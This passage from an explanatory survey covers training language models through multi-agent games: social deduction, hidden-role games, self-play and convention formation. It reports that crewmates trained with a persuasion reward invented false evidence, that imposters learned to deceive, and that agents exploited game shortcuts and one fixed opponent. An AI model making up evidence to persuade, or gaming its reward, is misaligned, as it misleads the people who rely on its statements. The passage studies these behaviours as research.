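where $t'$ is the time of the previous survey. Suppose three crewmates give the imposter probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, and a message raises these to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. The sum goes from 0.9 to 1.4, so the speaker gets 0.5. If it had turned the group against an innocent player, it would have lost reward. Like the answers about the photograph, each message is paid for its own effect.

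Unlike Jaques and colleagues' influence reward, Sarkar and colleagues' reward is given only for changes towards the truth. They can use it only because the program has access to the answer and someone has decided in advance which question matters.

### What each part of the training added

The untrained model and a larger untrained version with 7 billion parameters each won less than 20% of their games. Training on game rewards alone raised the win rate a lot. Adding the listening loss produced another large increase, and adding the speaking reward produced a small one. With all three, crewmates won about twice as often as with game rewards alone, and more than three times as often as the larger untrained model.

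Training on game rewards alone didn't teach the crewmates to find the imposter. A model that had already learned to listen soon lost the skill under this training and voted for every player with equal probability. Its better results probably came from choosing better moves, since crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks.

Most of the gain from the other two parts therefore came from learning to identify the imposter. The model could already express its guesses in understandable English, so the conversation improved once those guesses became more accurate. Model size mattered much less than training. After training on the listening loss alone, accuracy was 60% with 169 million parameters, 62% with 1.5 billion and 65% with 7 billion. The untrained models scored between 14 and 22%.

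It is harder to tell how much the discussion contributed. The listening loss covers everything a crewmate knows, so it rewards working out who was near the body as well as learning from messages. The comparisons change the training, but none removes the discussion. Giving crewmates messages from a different game would show how much they rely on what others say.

The researchers also trained imposters to beat the crewmates by reversing the speaking reward, then trained the crewmates against the new imposters. After a few repetitions, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51 and 56%, depending on the run. The imposters learned to imitate crewmates and accuse their accusers. This worked best on crewmates who had not seen the murder, because they tended to agree with whatever the others claimed. All these players were trained from the same model, so the results don't show how well the crewmates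 would play with people.

### Understanding or persuasion?

The listening loss rewards drawing the right conclusion from the evidence, which is understanding in a limited sense. The speaking reward measures persuasion, since it depends on what listeners believe after a statement and not on whether the statement was true.

The crewmates' messages reflect this. Some report real evidence, such as a player leaving the room where the body was, and others make it up. In one game, Purple's body lay in room (2,0), but a crewmate announced that Red had killed Blue in room (1,0). Blue was alive and spoke next. The group voted Red out, and Red was in fact the imposter.

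The reward discourages accusing the wrong player, so lying is rewarded only when the speaker has the right suspect. But a speaker that has learned to invent evidence will presumably also do so, just as convincingly, when it suspects the wrong player. The listening loss offers little protection, because if false stories usually point to the real imposter during training, a listener lowers its loss by believing them. Sarkar and colleagues consider the behaviour potentially dangerous outside the game and say that future work should train for truthfulness. They don't know whether the behaviour would persist in larger models, which may be better at recalling what they saw.

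### Winning by saying nothing

The crewmates also found ways to win without discussion. When all of them trained at once, they sometimes learned to stay silent and vote for whoever spoke, since only the imposter did. In other runs, they all waited in the starting room, where they would either see the murder or notice who left. These strategies won nearly every game at first, but they would fail against an imposter that knew about them or with a teammate unfamiliar with them.

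Sarkar and colleagues dealt with this by keeping one crewmate's weights fixed during training. That crewmate still talked and moved around, so the others could no longer treat either as proof of guilt. Lazaridou and colleagues had found that a fixed partner also helped in the picture game. When their speaker with the drift penalty trained with a fixed listener that already understood English, its success with people rose from 69% to 75%.

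Training also had to keep the models writing in English. When the penalty for drifting from English was too weak, every model trained on reward soon produced random tokens. Models also began to insert the tokens for game moves into their sentences, because training had made those tokens more likely everywhere. Training the models to predict their next observation as well made these insertions less common, because it gave them regular practice with ordinary text.

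### Is winning enough of a reward?

Many recent studies put language models into conversation without training them, as *The Collaboration Gap* did with its mazes. Such studies show what a model can already do with a partner. The studies below trained at least one model on games or conversations.

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained one player at a time among fixed language models, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In Werewolf, where villagers try to find the werewolves among them, the average reward reached 0.88 during training but ended at 0.38. In Avalon, where hidden players sabotage missions, it rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

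Training a model directly to name the hidden players from a partial transcript worked much better. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 55% to 78% in Avalon and from 46% to 65% in Werewolf. The gains were largest late in a game, when there was more evidence to combine. This supports Sarkar and colleagues' finding that crewmates need a separate reward for identifying the imposter.

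A study from the following month, *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), got far larger gains from training on wins and losses. It trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on three hidden-role games. The model first learned to imitate turns from games that stronger models had won. In reward training, it then played against Google's larger Gemma-3-27B, on a team with frozen copies of itself from before this stage.

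The program played each starting position eight times and compared the results. If $R_i$ is the reward in game $i$, every turn the model took in that game gets the credit

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}.$$

Suppose a win earns 1, a loss earns −1 and the model wins two of the eight games. Each turn in a winning game then gets about 1.73 and each turn in a losing game about −0.58. A useless remark in a winning game still gets credit, but comparing the eight games removes the luck of being dealt an easy role. This and the head start from imitation may explain why He and colleagues succeeded where Zhang and colleagues had trouble.

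### New games and new opponents

He and colleagues tested the model on the three training games and on three games it had never played. They also tried it against Qwen3.8-27B, an opponent it had not met in training. The table shows how often it won:

| Model | Training games, Gemma | New games, Gemma | Training games, new opponent | New games, new opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% | 46.4% | 31.9% |
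| After reward training | 81.1% | 54.4% | 57.2% | 37.5% |

Before any training, the model won 33.3% of the training games and 38.6% of the new ones against Gemma, so imitation taught it little that helped in new games. Learning from reward still improved its results when the game or the opponent changed, but by a smaller amount.

The 54.4% figure is also a favourable one. When the researchers repeated the training, the model reached 51.4% on new games and then fell to 38.1%, slightly lower than before reward training. Ten shorter runs averaged 45.8%. Longer training tended to make the model's messages formulaic and its habits rigid.

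The results also depended on which side the model played. When it had to find the hidden player, reward training raised its win rate against the new opponent from 40.8% to 57.2%. When it was hiding, its win rate against the new opponent stayed at 37.5%, although its win rate against Gemma rose from 51.9% to 74.4%. The model seems to have learned ways of finding the hidden player that work against other opponents, but its ways of hiding worked mainly on Gemma. In the training games, the share of its votes cast for a hidden player rose from 63% after imitation to 82%. It also became more open with private information and more likely to check claims against public evidence.

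The researchers compared three setups, in which the model being trained took a single seat, controlled its whole team, or played both sides. All three raised the win rate on the training games to about 68% early on, and the model that played both sides reached that rate without ever facing Gemma. With longer training, the single-seat model did best on new games. Its frozen teammates may have helped by making private conventions less useful, as Sarkar and colleagues' frozen crewmate did. In the tests, however, copies of the trained model filled every seat on its team, so the results in the table don't show how well it works with unfamiliar teammates.

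### Self-play and skills outside the game

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model by having it play against itself in three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, a tiny version of poker and a simple negotiation game. After this training, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning, up from 34.0%. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised its average only to 39.7%.

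A single model playing both sides gets opposite rewards for the same game, which makes training unstable. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a separate average reward for each role in each game and give credit only for doing better than that average. If the first player averages 0.2 and the second averages −0.2, a win worth 1 counts as 0.8 for the first and 1.2 for the second. Without these averages, the model gradually stopped reasoning before it moved, and its test scores fell.

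Self-play also worked better than training against a fixed opponent. A model trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning none of its games to 62.5% of them, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play, apparently because it had found ways to exploit that one opponent.

Much of the trained model's improvement in games may have come from learning to follow rules and give valid answers. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, it had an average win rate of 59.5% across six games, three of them new to it, while the base model had won 18.7% before self-play. But the standard version of the same model, which its developers had trained to follow instructions, won 57.6% without any self-play. *Stratagem* (2026) raises the related concern that a reward for winning doesn't favour reasoning that is useful elsewhere over tricks that work in one game.

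SPIRAL also provides little evidence about communication, because players with completely opposed interests have no reason to inform each other. Liu and colleagues suggest cooperative games as a next step.

### Short names shared with a partner

Drift is harmful when outsiders have to understand the agents, but people also adapt their language to a particular partner, as the students with the picture cards did when they settled on short labels. A language model that never does this will be tiresome to work with because it will keep describing the same thing in full.

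*Talk Less, Interact Better* (2024) tests whether existing models adapt in this way during a conversation without further training. Two studies from 2025 train models to do so. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) trains them on examples from natural human conversations. The trained models became significantly better at forming conventions in a repeated picture game, although they had not been trained on that game.

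*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) uses simulated games between a speaker model and a listener model. Both receive the same set of pictures, and each picture is the target once per block, in random order. Both also receive all earlier descriptions and guesses, so the speaker has a record of whether a description such as "the dancer" was enough for a correct guess.

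As the title indicates, the method takes into account both whether communication succeeds and how much the speaker says. If only success counted, the speaker would have no reason to shorten a description that already worked, just as the agents in Task & Talk had no reason to save words, and if only brevity counted, it would do best to say as little as possible. When both count, the speaker benefits from using a short name once the listener has shown that it understands.
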